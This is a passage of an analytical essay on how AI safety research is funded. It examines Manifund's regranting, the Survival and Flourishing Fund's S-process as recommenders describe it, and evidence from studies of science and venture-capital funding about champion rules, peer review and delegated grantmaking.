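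The result depends heavily on these choices. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52m depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Counting only the certain $108m cuts the return to 36 times and the value of the regrants to about $5.15m, just short of the whole budget. The one-fifth share is a guess as well. Four of the seven founders Resolution names came from Timaeus, which would justify a larger share, but Coefficient Giving describes the grant as support for a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving, who came from the British government's AI Security Institute.

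More fundamentally, the calculation ignores what would have happened without the regrants. Even if Timaeus' share of the Resolution grant is worth $32m, the regrants are worth $5.2m only if they raised the chance of that outcome by about 16 percentage points. That is possible for the first money a team receives, but hard to reconcile with Richardson's view that the other funding would probably have come anyway. The $32m is also what Coefficient Giving is prepared to spend, mostly on work that Resolution has yet to do. Unlike an investor, who can sell shares at a profit even if the company later fails, a donor gains nothing unless the research makes AI safer.

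Manifund cited five other successes to donors: Rob Long's consciousness research, Neuronpedia together with the independent researcher Joseph Bloom, WMDP, ChinaTalk and Apollo Research. Including Timaeus, the six received about $740,000, or 14 per cent of all the money regranted. Manifund had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank its past regrants with hindsight, and chose the top five and the eighth as its examples. Manifund argued that because a few grants produce most of the benefit, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program".

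A few great successes can justify many failures, but when a programme funds many promising people, some of them would probably have prospered whoever chose them. Manifund does not compare its grantees with applicants it turned down or with another funder's grantees from the same months. At least two of the six, Timaeus and Apollo, also received money through SFF in 2023. Bloom probably did too, since SFF's list includes a $52,000 Lightspeed award for "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study".

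Manifund also argued that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible, because most specialists know a few good projects that a busy foundation has missed. It is a reason to keep budgets small and appoint new regrantors often, since the same person's fifth $100,000 may be no better spent than the professional's last.

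It advised donors to look at who had made the best returns on past grants. If those returns are measured by later fundraising, this would repeat the weakness of the Future Fund's bonus, because regrantors would gain influence by backing what Coefficient Giving comes to like. A regrantor who kept a good theory group going on $50,000 a year would get no credit unless a larger funder eventually funded it too.

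## What S-process recommenders say about it

The reviews of regranting came from the staff who ran the programmes, while the frankest accounts of the S-process come from two people who made its decisions. Zvi was a recommender in 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and has written about three of those rounds. Zach, who sat on the main track in 2026, criticised that year's round in *SFF is very suboptimal*.

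Zvi and Zach filled five of about 42 recommenders' places in those four rounds. Many of the other recommenders are anonymous. In 2024, for example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) named only six of its twelve. People with strong feelings about a process are more likely to write about it, and both men hoped Lightcone Commons, where Zvi was due to earn fees as an evaluator, would do better. Zvi is still positive about SFF overall, while Zach thinks it carries out a good idea badly. Both say that recommenders have far too little time. The organisers corrected many details of Zach's post but did not dispute that the work takes longer than they tell people to expect.

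### 2021: more money than good applications

Zvi's first round distributed $9.6m on the advice of six recommenders. SFF has no formal connection with effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, and Zvi does not consider himself part of it. But he found that most of the money went to applications with effective-altruist branding in their titles. He thought most of his colleagues reasoned in the movement's terms, whether or not they accepted the label. One colleague shared many of his doubts, and together they changed some decisions but mostly failed to get their main points across.

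The six still found more to fund together than any of them would have alone. The software let recommenders choose "hold" to save money for a later round. Zvi believed that each recommender, if given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. Together they spent nearly all of it. This is fairly direct evidence that a panel funds a wider set of projects than a single decision-maker, because it compares the panel with its own members. Most of the money stayed within one movement, though, so the extra projects may have added more organisations than new ideas.

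With so much money available, an applicant needed only one recommender who preferred the project to "hold". Zvi described the process as a series of filters. Recommenders asked whether the project fitted a cause they cared about, whether they knew the people, whether it could backfire and whether anything about it made them uncomfortable. Applicants did best if they asked for a lot of money, had a plan that was easy to explain and already had solid results. A strange project could pass these filters, though less easily than a conventional one.

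The Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians, is an example of how an unusual applicant could lose out. Zvi was excited by its attempt to solve hard mathematical problems that might matter for AI safety. He later regretted not giving it more money, and blamed the shape of the default curve and the institute's reasonable request.

Knowing the right people helped applicants. Insiders were more likely to hear about the round and to know what recommenders wanted to read. A recommender who knew an applicant, or a friend of theirs, could skip hours of checking. Familiar applicants also got the benefit of the doubt. Zvi, who didn't know the team at Ought, at first thought its research assistant would do harm. Much of his colleagues' enthusiasm seemed to him to come from knowing the people. After asking around, he stopped trying to prevent others from funding Ought, although he was still unsure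 what it was doing.

Very close ties to a recommender worked against an applicant. The panel decided that Zvi had a conflict of interest over Lightcone Infrastructure because he often wrote on its forum and had a close friend there. He believed this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money, although other recommenders were free to fund it. Applicants therefore benefited most when several recommenders knew and trusted them, but not so well that they had to recuse themselves.

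An outsider could still win a grant, as the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) did. ALLFED studies how to feed people after a nuclear war. Recommenders worried about whether it could grow, whether its ideas would work and whether it had overstated its impact by using the same annual probability of nuclear war for every future year. Zvi agreed that this was an error, because each year without a war is evidence for a lower probability. But he suspected that the panel was holding an outsider to a stricter standard than it applied to insiders, and he thought the dispute reduced the grant. ALLFED at first defended its method, then revised the estimate after several hours of discussion with him.

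Recommenders could also look for applicants themselves. Zvi invited Emergent Ventures India, the Indian branch of the economist Tyler Cowen's programme of grants to promising individuals, because he already admired Cowen's ability to spot talent. It came from outside effective altruism and was the only applicant he managed to bring in.

Some of the money went to another grantmaker, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which had its own managers. The argument was that such funds could make small grants and find projects that SFF's recommenders had no time to assess. Zvi thought the grant was far too generous. Passing money on like this adds variety only if the second set of grantmakers chooses differently from the first.

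### How colleagues softened the champion rule

Recommenders in 2021 could not stop each other's grants, but they could argue against them. Several recommenders wanted to fund projects that others considered harmful, and many of those projects received nothing. Because the recommenders were trying to cooperate, a strong objection could influence funding even though the software did not take it into account. Deferring to such objections is one remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but it also made a controversial project's chance of funding depend on how readily its supporter gave in.

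The original rules let any recommender keep a grant off the published list without stopping the payment. Zvi realised that if he had this power and did not use it, people would take his silence as approval. Other recommenders made the same point, and the panel voted unanimously to give the power up. If the panel had kept it, the public list would have left out the grants recommenders disagreed about most, which best show whether the champion rule works.

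One grant on the list went to AI Objectives, a project funded through the organisation Foresight. Zvi thought some of its research was worthwhile but objected strongly to its political aims, and it was the only funded project he considered actively harmful. He would have used his power to keep it off the list, so a committee that required unanimity would have refused it.

### 2024: too many good applications

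By 2024 money was scarce compared with the number of good applications. Zvi had well over 100 to evaluate, more than twice as many as in 2021, and thought their quality was higher. He gave speculators much of the credit, because they had already filtered out weak proposals. About $1m depended on his decisions alone.

This made the champion rule much more demanding. In 2021 a project got money if one person thought funding it was better than saving the money. In 2024 it had to be among the best projects that person had seen, because Zvi knew he could not fund even all of his top choices. A modestly promising project with one mild supporter could therefore get a grant in a rich year and nothing in a competitive one, even if nobody's opinion of it had changed.

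Zvi read most applications once, looked at a few linked documents and moved on if the project seemed unlikely to reach his threshold. He usually called the most promising applicants for 30 to 60 minutes and spent little more time on them outside the group discussions. He felt most confident when he had one signal that was hard to fake, such as a major accomplishment he could verify, or someone he trusted who worked on the project or vouched for it. He asked himself whether this favoured insiders and answered, "Oh, hell yes". He tried to correct for the bias but doubted he had done enough.

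A recommender who has no preference for insiders may still fund more of them, because they take less time to assess. SFF asks recommenders for about 30 hours of work. If meetings take 10 of those hours, the other 20 leave roughly 12 minutes for each of 100 applications. An hour-long call with a stranger then uses the time meant for five applicants, while a trusted friend's recommendation might settle the same question in a minute.

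Zvi tried to counteract the tendency to fund familiar work. He raised the scores of organisations he thought would have trouble explaining themselves to other funders. He lowered the value he assigned to large grants for groups that could raise money elsewhere, such as METR and MIRI. He also marked down programmes that recruit and train people, partly because he expected other recommenders to favour them. He still valued agent foundations, but less than in 2021, because he thought AI might advance too quickly for slow research to pay off.

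This kind of judgement can add more variety than a simple difference of opinion, because it directs money to whatever the rest of the field overlooks. It also depends on the individual recommender. In 2025 the freedom track, on which Zvi was again one of three recommenders, supplied nearly all of MIRI's $1.6m. Either he changed his mind about large grants to MIRI or one of his colleagues was much keener on them than he had been.

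He still wanted to make small grants to groups like METR to show his endorsement. Some small grants on SFF's lists may therefore be gestures of approval, and a project with money from two tracks may have only one serious supporter.

Zvi's colleagues were often reluctant to take risks, and he found it hard to get people to fund abstract mathematics that might matter enormously but would probably lead nowhere. Organisations that return for more money also have to show results each time, which is harder for a theory group than for one that publishes regular reports. Both problems may help explain why agent foundations received so little funding in 2024, before two recommenders from MIRI joined the main track.

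Zvi's own advice had also made the applications less informative. After 2021 he explained publicly that large requests and clear stories did well, partly so that insiders would not be the only ones to know. In 2024 he saw many applicants telling such stories and asking for far more than they had ever spent. He tried to reward modest requests, and at least one other recommender penalised greedy ones.

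The freedom track added less variety than its name suggests. Few applications made a strong case about freedom, and when Zvi asked how much weight to give the subject, he was told to give it some but not to ignore everything else. He raised the scores of projects directly about freedom and otherwise judged the whole pool as a main-track recommender would. Because the track was small, he also had less opportunity to divide the reading or to hear that he had misjudged a project.

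### 2026: 200 applications and the same 30 hours

In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi (July 2026) reported that the basic S-process had not changed since his first round, apart from the filter at the start, but that the amount of money and the number of applications had both grown. The table divides the money by each recommender's 30 official hours. For 2024, it uses the total that SFF announced, which is slightly higher than the sum of the awards on SFF's list.

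| Round | Recommenders | Applications | Money recommended | Money per official hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, second half | 6 | Under half the 2024 number | $9.6m | $53,000 |
| 2024 | 12 | Well over 100 | $19.9m | $55,000 |
| 2025 | 12 | About 120 | $34.3m | $95,000 |
| 2026, main round | 12 | About 200 | $63.1m | $175,000 |

The S-process uses more people than a foundation, but they spend much less time on each dollar. A full-time grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who directs $30m a year handles about $15,000 per hour of work. Recommenders often work more than 30 hours, and Zvi has sometimes worked several times as long. But even if all twelve had worked 90 hours in 2026, each hour of their work would have covered $58,000.

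Zvi felt short of time in 2026, although he knew the process well and had assessed many of the applicants before. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications. Zach had expected 30 hours to be enough, but it was not. At one stage, SFF asked recommenders to spend an hour rating their interest in 150 to 200 applications from 0 to 4. That allows 18 to 24 seconds per application, which is enough to recognise a name but not to understand a new theory. Zach thinks he read no application in full, and recommenders often relied on AI-written summaries.

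Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the organisation behind SFF's rounds, replied to *SFF is very suboptimal* with a list of corrections. He said recommenders had to skim all the applications, of which there were about 80 more than in 2025, but form opinions on only 50. He added that they could claim proposals for closer study, so they divided the work more than Zach had suggested.

If all twelve recommenders did only this minimum, they would produce 600 opinions on 200 applications, an average of three per application. Far fewer than twelve people may therefore seriously consider a given project. In the earlier example, where each decider independently had a 0.1 probability of saying yes, an unusual project would have a 72 per cent chance of at least one yes from twelve deciders, but only a 27 per cent chance from three. Many recommenders probably did more than the minimum, and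 a good skim can direct a project to the person most likely to appreciate it. But if recommenders pick the names they already know, familiar projects will get more than three opinions and unusual ones fewer.

Zach also doubted that the curves always represented people's opinions. One experienced recommender had entered curves in which no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7m, and changed some of them after Zach disagreed. A fellow recommender thought Zach might be referring to them and said the limit made more sense in context. Zach suspected many people had left the settings for matching pledges at their default values, since SFF explained the details only at the end of the process.

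Errors of this kind can spread funding more widely than recommenders intended. If a recommender sets the same low ceiling for every applicant, the software moves on to their next choice sooner, and more organisations get grants. So a long list of recipients may reflect how recommenders used the software as well as their preferences.

Zach also criticised SFF's weak institutional memory and said that recommenders often lack information that professional grantmakers have. But some recommenders do return. Of those SFF named in 2025, Zvi, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman had also served in 2024, all on the smaller tracks. Their memory mainly helps them judge previous applicants, so new applicants may still be at a disadvantage.

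The application form may deter some newcomers. Zach called it exceptionally long and thought it kept promising projects from applying. But one commenter, used to applications of over 100 pages for the American National Institutes of Health, found the Survival and Flourishing Fund's form much easier. The form may therefore be a bigger obstacle for independent researchers than for university scientists. Ethan defended its length, arguing that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, which would compete with serious ones for attention. The fund also requires individuals to have an agreement with a charity before they apply, which is easier for people who already have contacts at one.

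He also answered the complaint that applicants wait five months for a decision by noting that speculators had approved more than $8m in grants in April and May 2026 alone. These faster grants were substantial, equal to about an eighth of what the main round later recommended, but they went only to applicants who could persuade a speculator.

Zach did not want donors to abandon the basic idea. He liked that people with different perspectives could each get their favourite projects funded without the donor giving up control. He guessed that SFF achieved more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget, and considered it substantially better than nothing. A fellow recommender endorsed his whole post. Zach predicted that at least three of the other five main-track recommenders would also report a negative experience. If SFF published a survey of them, it would be a useful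 check on his account.

Zvi thought Zach's specific criticisms were valid. He was more hopeful about improvement, because the software had got better during the round and AI tools had helped. His preferred solution was to let evaluators specialise, as Lightcone Commons does, although this means fewer people look at each proposal.

In 2021 Zvi had instead suggested hiring people to research every applicant before the recommenders started. This would reduce the insiders' advantage by giving recommenders basic facts about applicants they didn't know. But he worried that recommenders would then favor whatever the researchers could evaluate, so the ideas hardest to evaluate might remain at a disadvantage.

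### Limits on advocacy

Zach also reported that SFF had recently tried confusing eligibility rules, some meant to stop "advocacy" projects from receiving a large fraction of its grants. He said the rules wasted recommenders' time, left applicants uncertain and risked excluding good projects. Habryka's complaint that SFF blocked speculation grants to advocacy groups in the same year suggests the restriction affected both ways of getting money.

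A rule like this limits variety more firmly than a shortage of time does. An overworked recommender can still champion an unfamiliar project, but no recommender can help an ineligible applicant. Someone who read the 2026 grant list without knowing about the rule could wrongly conclude that the recommenders had little interest in advocacy.

A donor may have good reasons to limit this kind of spending, and a limit could increase variety if advocacy groups would otherwise receive most of the money. But the limit is a decision made centrally. It also fits awkwardly with Tallinn's stated priorities, such as speed limits and off-switches for AI, which governments may be unlikely to adopt unless someone argues for them.

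The recommender who endorsed Zach's post had another concern that they considered more serious than anything he had mentioned, but they did not say what it was. SFF had suggested that they wait to write about it until SFF settled a policy in September. They later decided not to write about it at all, explaining that Lightcone Commons had by then solved many of the problems and that publishing would feel like "kicking SFF when they're down".

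## What studies of science and venture funding found

Grant lists and recommenders' accounts cannot show what other people would have chosen from the same applications. Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of this question in AI safety. The closest evidence comes from medical research, energy technology and venture capital, where researchers had access to reviewers' private scores and could work out what different rules would have selected.

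Those fields are larger and more anonymous than AI safety. A medical school can find more than a hundred reviewers who don't know whose proposal they are reading. AI safety grantmakers are few, they know one another, and many work with the applicants' friends and former colleagues.

### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

The case for delegation assumes that ordinary review puts unusual work at a disadvantage. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this at an American medical school that was offering seed grants for research on hormone-related disease. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers, some of whom specialized in the disease. Each reviewer received about 15 of the 150 proposals at random and scored their likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who the applicants or other reviewers were. There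 were 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs in total.

To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with terms from a standard medical vocabulary. A proposal counted as more novel if more of its pairs of terms had never appeared together in the published literature. A little novelty raised scores, but high novelty lowered them, mainly for the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight-line estimate, which misses this pattern, put the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel.

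Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random but could not do the same for novelty, so they could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. Their estimate of the penalty uses only the 689 pairings for applicants from the host university, because it adjusts for details such as the applicant's publication record. An unusual pair of medical keywords is only a rough sign of a new idea.

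The reviewers gave very novel proposals lower scores, but disagreed about them no more than about others. If novel work had divided opinion more, each extra reviewer would have had a good chance of strongly supporting it. Instead, fewer reviewers would be enthusiastic about a novel proposal than about a conventional one of the same quality. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that averaging more opinions would not help. Adding different kinds of people might, but the study didn't test this, because everyone on the panel was an accomplished medical researcher.

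The reviewer whose expertise was closest to a proposal also scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewer did, probably because specialists notice more flaws. An agent foundations researcher might therefore judge agent foundations work more harshly than an outsider would.

That may not hold when reviewers can see applicants' names. Boudreau and colleagues discuss a study by Li of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, where committee members knew the applicants and talked to each other. The committees favoured proposals that cited a member's work, but they also seemed better at judging the quality of those proposals. AI safety funding is much more like the NIH committees than the blind experiment, and Manifund's regrantors often fund work that extends their own.

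### When one person can overrule the reviewers

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, collects outside reviews of proposals but lets a single programme director disregard them when recommending which proposals to fund. The agency's head nearly always accepts the recommendations. Programme directors are technical experts on three-year terms, and each designs a programme around a problem, such as how to make cheaper batteries for electric cars.

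Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, obtained reviewers' scores for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. For each programme, they worked out which proposals would have won if the agency had funded those with the highest average scores. The battery programme, for example, funded 9 of 74 proposals, so its cut-off was the ninth-highest average. Of 165 completed projects, 55 per cent had scored below their programme's cut-off. If the directors' choices had been unrelated to the scores, the figure would have been closer to 69 per cent. The directors therefore agreed with the reviewers somewhat more often than they would have by chance, but far less often than a panel that followed the scores.

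A proposal's best review mattered more than its worst. On a five-point scale, an extra point on the highest score was associated with a 16-percentage-point higher chance of selection. Once Goldstein and Kearney accounted for the highest score, the lowest made no clear difference. Among proposals with the same average score, those that divided the reviewers were more likely to be selected. They estimated that a proposal with scores of 1, 3 and 5 was about 27 percentage points more likely to be selected than one with three scores of 3, although this result weakened when they left out proposals with fewer than three reviews.

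It is less certain that the directors chose newer ideas. Goldstein and Kearney checked whether any of 15 words in the reviewers' comments predicted selection after accounting for the score. Only "creative" did, and it appeared in just 2 per cent of reviews. "Novel" was ten times as common but did not predict selection.

Projects from below the cut-off did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and commercial progress. The clearest exception was that projects whose lowest score was unusually low were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. The study has no results for the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down, which might have done better than either group. Even the oldest projects were only about six years old, which is early for energy technology.

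This is good evidence that a person with discretion funds different projects from a panel that averages its scores. It is much weaker evidence on whether to have many such people. Each ARPA-E director sees every proposal in a programme, and staff told Goldstein and Kearney that directors are encouraged to fund a variety of technical approaches. A regrantor sees only a few proposals and isn't responsible for the overall mix. In these respects the directors are more like grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. The ARPA-E evidence therefore supports discretion inside a central funder at least as well as it supports regranting.

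In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018), Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits research that has a clear mission and involves early-stage technologies. AI safety fits that description fairly well. But they also count designing programmes and actively managing projects among the model's key elements, and most regrantors and SFF recommenders do neither.

Someone could repeat the ARPA-E measurement in AI safety fairly easily. Coefficient Giving's staff could privately score a sample of SFF's applications before the recommenders decided. The share of SFF's grants in that sample that fell below the staff's cut-off would show how much the two groups disagree. Because the staff would have read every proposal in the sample, the difference could not come from SFF finding proposals the staff hadn't seen.

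### Golden tickets

Some research funders let each member of an ordinary review panel choose one proposal per round to fund without the other reviewers' agreement. Feliciani, in *Wildcard in the review panel*, calls this right a "golden ticket". It is meant for a promising proposal that the usual process would probably reject.

Denmark's Villum Foundation runs a scheme of this kind, the Villum Experiment, which made its first awards in 2017. It gives DKK 1m to 2m (very roughly $150,000 to $300,000) for up to two years. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025*, panels that decide by consensus may exclude breakthrough ideas that at first look too risky or even naive.

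The Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* sets out the rules for 2025. Three of the 21 reviewers independently rate each application without seeing the applicant's name. Each reviewer can cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. The other grants follow the panel's ranking. Foundation representatives then look at the applicants' CVs and can disqualify people, but they don't change the order.

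In 2020 the Villum Foundation (2020) chose 51 projects from nearly 500 applications. With 21 reviewers and three readers per application, each reviewer would read about 70 applications, and decisive votes could settle up to 40 per cent of the grants. To win a decisive vote, a project would need one of its three readers to prefer it to almost everything else they read, or at least to everything else that would otherwise be rejected. A regrantor with money to spare would apply a less demanding version of this champion rule.

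It is harder to say whether the tickets lead to more original research. When the evaluation began, the Villum Foundation expected it to take some years to learn whether the programme encouraged new ideas. Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions* reports interviews with 24 recipients, who described mainstream funding as conservative and controlling. This is weak evidence, since people who have just won money for unconventional work have good reason to see mainstream funding that way. *A study of the influence of blind peer review*, also from Aarhus University, sets out a broader evaluation of the scheme. The most useful comparison would be between projects that needed a golden ticket and projects that ranked high enough without one.

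Anonymity may explain part of whatever the evaluation finds. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) describes the Villum scheme as one of the few that hide applicants' identities from reviewers. Its reviewers also don't discuss the proposals. Together, these rules make it hard for a reviewer to give a ticket to a friend. In AI safety, a reviewer could often guess the applicant from the idea alone.

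A funder could test golden tickets by giving them to a random half of its reviewers. *The experimental research funder's handbook*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), makes the general case for such experiments. The Future Fund assigned budgets partly at random, which could have served as one.

### One champion or a majority

Venture capital firms, which lose money when they decide badly, use the champion rule. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American firms and received 35 replies. For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60 per cent let a single partner approve a deal whatever the others think, and another 30 per cent let one partner approve it unless someone vetoes it. In practice, an enthusiastic champion was enough at 90 per cent of the firms, so partners seem to use the veto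 rarely.

Only 20 per cent of the firms use the pure champion rule at the next stage, and even fewer use it for more mature companies. The same firms change their rules as companies grow, so the type of investment probably explains the difference. The firms say they use the champion rule to catch outliers, as Malenko, Nanda and colleagues report in *Catching outliers*, the version of their paper that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024.

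They explain why this could work with a model in which a project's value is the sum of several qualities and each partner can judge only one of them. Suppose one partner judges the idea, another the team and a third the plan. One project scores 3 on each, for a total of 9. Another scores 20 for its idea and −2 for both the team and the plan, for a total of 16. A majority would reject the second project even though it is worth more. If extreme scores are fairly common, most outstanding projects will look like the second one, with one great strength and several ordinary or weak points.

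Malenko and colleagues worked through an example in which five partners can together judge a quarter of the qualities that matter. They assumed that most projects are bad and a few are extremely good.

| Rule | Votes needed | Chance that an investment returns at least ten times its cost | Chance that at least one of 25 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | 1 of 5 | 3.2% | 56% |
| Majority | 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 20% |
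| Unanimity | 5 of 5 | 0.65% | 15% |

Actual returns are at least as uneven as the model requires. In data on 8,603 financing rounds, at least three-quarters of seed investments returned nothing, while the top 1 per cent returned about 125 times their cost or more. In the latest-stage rounds, the top 1 per cent returned about 20 times their cost or more.

Some AI safety agendas probably resemble the project with a brilliant idea and a weak plan. Manifund also believes that a few grants produce most of the benefit, and the champion rule does best when that is true. But three of the model's assumptions are problematic in AI safety.

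In the example, partners are assumed to learn unrelated things about a project, which Malenko and colleagues acknowledge exaggerates the advantage of the champion rule. Regrantors who consult the same people, as may have happened with the acausal research on Manifund, have less separate information than the partners in the example.

The model's result also depends on partners sharing a goal. When each partner cares mostly about the quality they personally assess, they champion too many pet projects, and a rule that requires more votes works better. An investment firm's partners share an interest in its profits. AI safety grantmakers share the goal of avoiding catastrophe, but some also run or advise organisations that apply for grants.

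The last assumption is that a bad decision loses only the money invested. That is true for an investor, but a grant can also hurt other people. When Malenko and colleagues reversed their model so that a few projects were disastrous, unanimity became the safest rule, because one partner who noticed the flaw could stop the project. Like the unilateralist's curse, this result supports a veto only for the few grants that could do serious damage. The FTX Future Fund's rules were close to those of the firms that let one partner invest unless someone objects.

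### Judging alone and judging together

A survey shows which rules investors use, but not how well the rules work. In *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, Fitzgerald and Ray (2025) studied the internal records of an American accelerator, which invests $150,000 to $200,000 in each young company it selects and trains the founders for 12 weeks. The records cover 9,068 applications between 2017 and 2019 and more than 18,500 scores from 24 judges.

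The accelerator chose the companies with the best average score after a second interview. Fitzgerald and Ray compared this with a champion rule that would have ranked companies by their highest single score. The two rules disagreed about 111 companies. The 48 chosen on average score were less likely to go out of business and raised more money afterwards than the 63 that only the champion rule would have chosen. However, Fitzgerald and Ray found some evidence that the champion rule was better at identifying the most successful companies.

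The accelerator funded and trained the 48 companies but not the 63, so some of the 48 may have survived because of that help. This difference makes the result about outliers more impressive, since the champions' favourites had to succeed without the accelerator's money.

Before the interviews, each judge scored the written applications alone. Judges gave the same company a score 8 to 11 per cent higher if they shared a gender, ethnicity or school with one of its founders. The preference was strongest when hard facts were scarce, such as when a company had no revenue or its founders had never started one before. Scores from judges who shared one of these traits with a founder also predicted the company's performance less accurately, so the preference probably reflected bias rather than inside knowledge.

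Fitzgerald and Ray could no longer detect the preference in the scores judges gave after interviewing the founders together and discussing them. Companies that won on these scores did better than companies that would have won on the judges' solo scores. This comparison has the same weakness as the earlier one, because the accelerator helped only the first group. The judges had also met the founders by then, which would have made their scores more accurate even without a discussion.

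A regrantor is in a similar position to the solo judge, because the applicant is often a new researcher with few results and the regrantor may decide after one conversation. In AI safety, the shared trait might be having attended the same training programme, using the same online forum or holding the same view about how soon dangerous AI will arrive.

Discussion at the accelerator removed preferences that only some judges had, so the S-process's meetings should help with biases of that kind. But if all the recommenders know and like the same applicants, none of them is well placed to notice the bias. Zvi's colleagues in 2021 thought about conflicts of interest, yet he still saw insiders get the benefit of the doubt.

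Meetings may also reduce the disagreement that a champion rule depends on. Judges' scores after the first group interview differed from their earlier scores by 15 to 25 per cent on average. Fitzgerald and Ray treat the revised scores as better, and for most companies they probably were, but some of the opinions that changed may have been unusual and right. A funder could keep both sets of scores and let recommenders spend a small part of their money according to the earlier set.

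### How much of a good record is luck

Delegated schemes also depend on choosing good deciders, and Manifund has suggested looking at whose past grants did best. Jang and Kaplan (2025) examined the choices of one early-stage venture firm in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*. The firm had some ability to pick companies, but its choices were noisy. Only 32 per cent of the companies it backed went on to raise more than $10m in venture funding.

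The firm's opinion of a company's team best predicted whether the company would raise its first $1m. It didn't explain larger financings or eventual success. The market and the product mattered more for those. Manifund likewise looks for regrantors with good taste in people. If research works similarly, such regrantors may be better at finding people who will get their next grant than at finding people whose ideas will turn out to be right.

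In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) studied whole portfolios and found that even the best-performing portfolios did no better than the luckiest ones in a random draw would. This can fit with Jang and Kaplan's result, since a firm may choose better than chance among its own applicants even if the differences between successful firms are mostly luck.

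For regranting, this means that six successes among about 200 projects are weak evidence of which regrantors are skilled. Giving larger budgets to those with the best records could therefore concentrate money without improving decisions. If nobody can reliably identify the best projects in advance, a funder also loses little expected quality by spreading its money over several plausible agendas, which weakens one argument against variety.

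### Giving everyone a budget

The most extreme form of delegation would make every scientist a funder. In 2014, the computer scientist Johan Bollen and several colleagues proposed that each scientist receive an equal sum every year and give a fixed share of everything they receive through the system to other scientists. If the yearly sum is $50,000 and the share is one half, a scientist who receives another $150,000 from colleagues keeps $100,000 and gives away $100,000. Popular scientists therefore also become important funders, much as some people whose organisations Manifund had funded later became regrantors.

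In a steady state, the average scientist's yearly receipts R consist of the basic sum b and the average donation, which is a fraction F of everyone's receipts:

R = b + F × R, so R = b / (1 − F).

If b is $50,000 and F is one half, the average scientist receives $100,000 and keeps $50,000. The system costs no more than the basic payments, however often the money changes hands.

*Collective allocation of science funding* describes a simulation of the scheme based on 37 million articles and 770 million citations between them. The simulated money was distributed much like that of the NIH and the National Science Foundation, with much lower administrative costs. The proposal presents this as an advantage, and it is one for a government that wants to save time on applications. But it also shows that letting every scientist allocate funds can leave the overall distribution much as it was, which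 should concern anyone who hopes to widen the range of research.

The simulation used citations to estimate whom scientists would fund. Real scientists might give more to neglected work if they knew that popular colleagues were already well funded. They might also make deals with friends, which is why the proposal requires anonymous donations. Anonymity would be hard to maintain among a few hundred people who know each other's work.

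The scheme would protect small agendas better than a majority vote does. If 80 researchers work on one agenda and 20 on another, and everyone gives only to colleagues on their own agenda, the smaller one keeps 20 per cent of the money indefinitely. But an idea with only one supporter gets only one basic payment. It would get more under regranting if that supporter happened to have a budget.

The ecologist Marten Scheffer, who worked with Bollen on the idea, persuaded the Dutch parliament to ask the national research funder for a pilot, according to the basic-income network BIEN. A trial with real money would show whether scientists give to the people they cite.

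### Freedom for the recipient

Funders can also encourage more adventurous research by changing the terms of their grants, rather than who awards them. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied life scientists chosen between 1993 and 1995 by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long-term, flexible support. According to Slate, the economists compared them with winners of other prestigious early-career awards, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, who were probably of similar ability. The Hughes scientists produced more highly cited papers than the comparison group, which relied on ordinary NIH grants, and were more likely to move into new areas.

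The economists could not assign the awards at random, so the institute may have spotted promise that their comparison did not account for. But if the result is right, a central funder could encourage new agendas by promising able people several years of money and tolerating early failure, without changing who makes the decisions. Many regrants do the opposite. Timaeus's first request, for example, covered only six months, so its founders had to look for more money almost as soon as they started.
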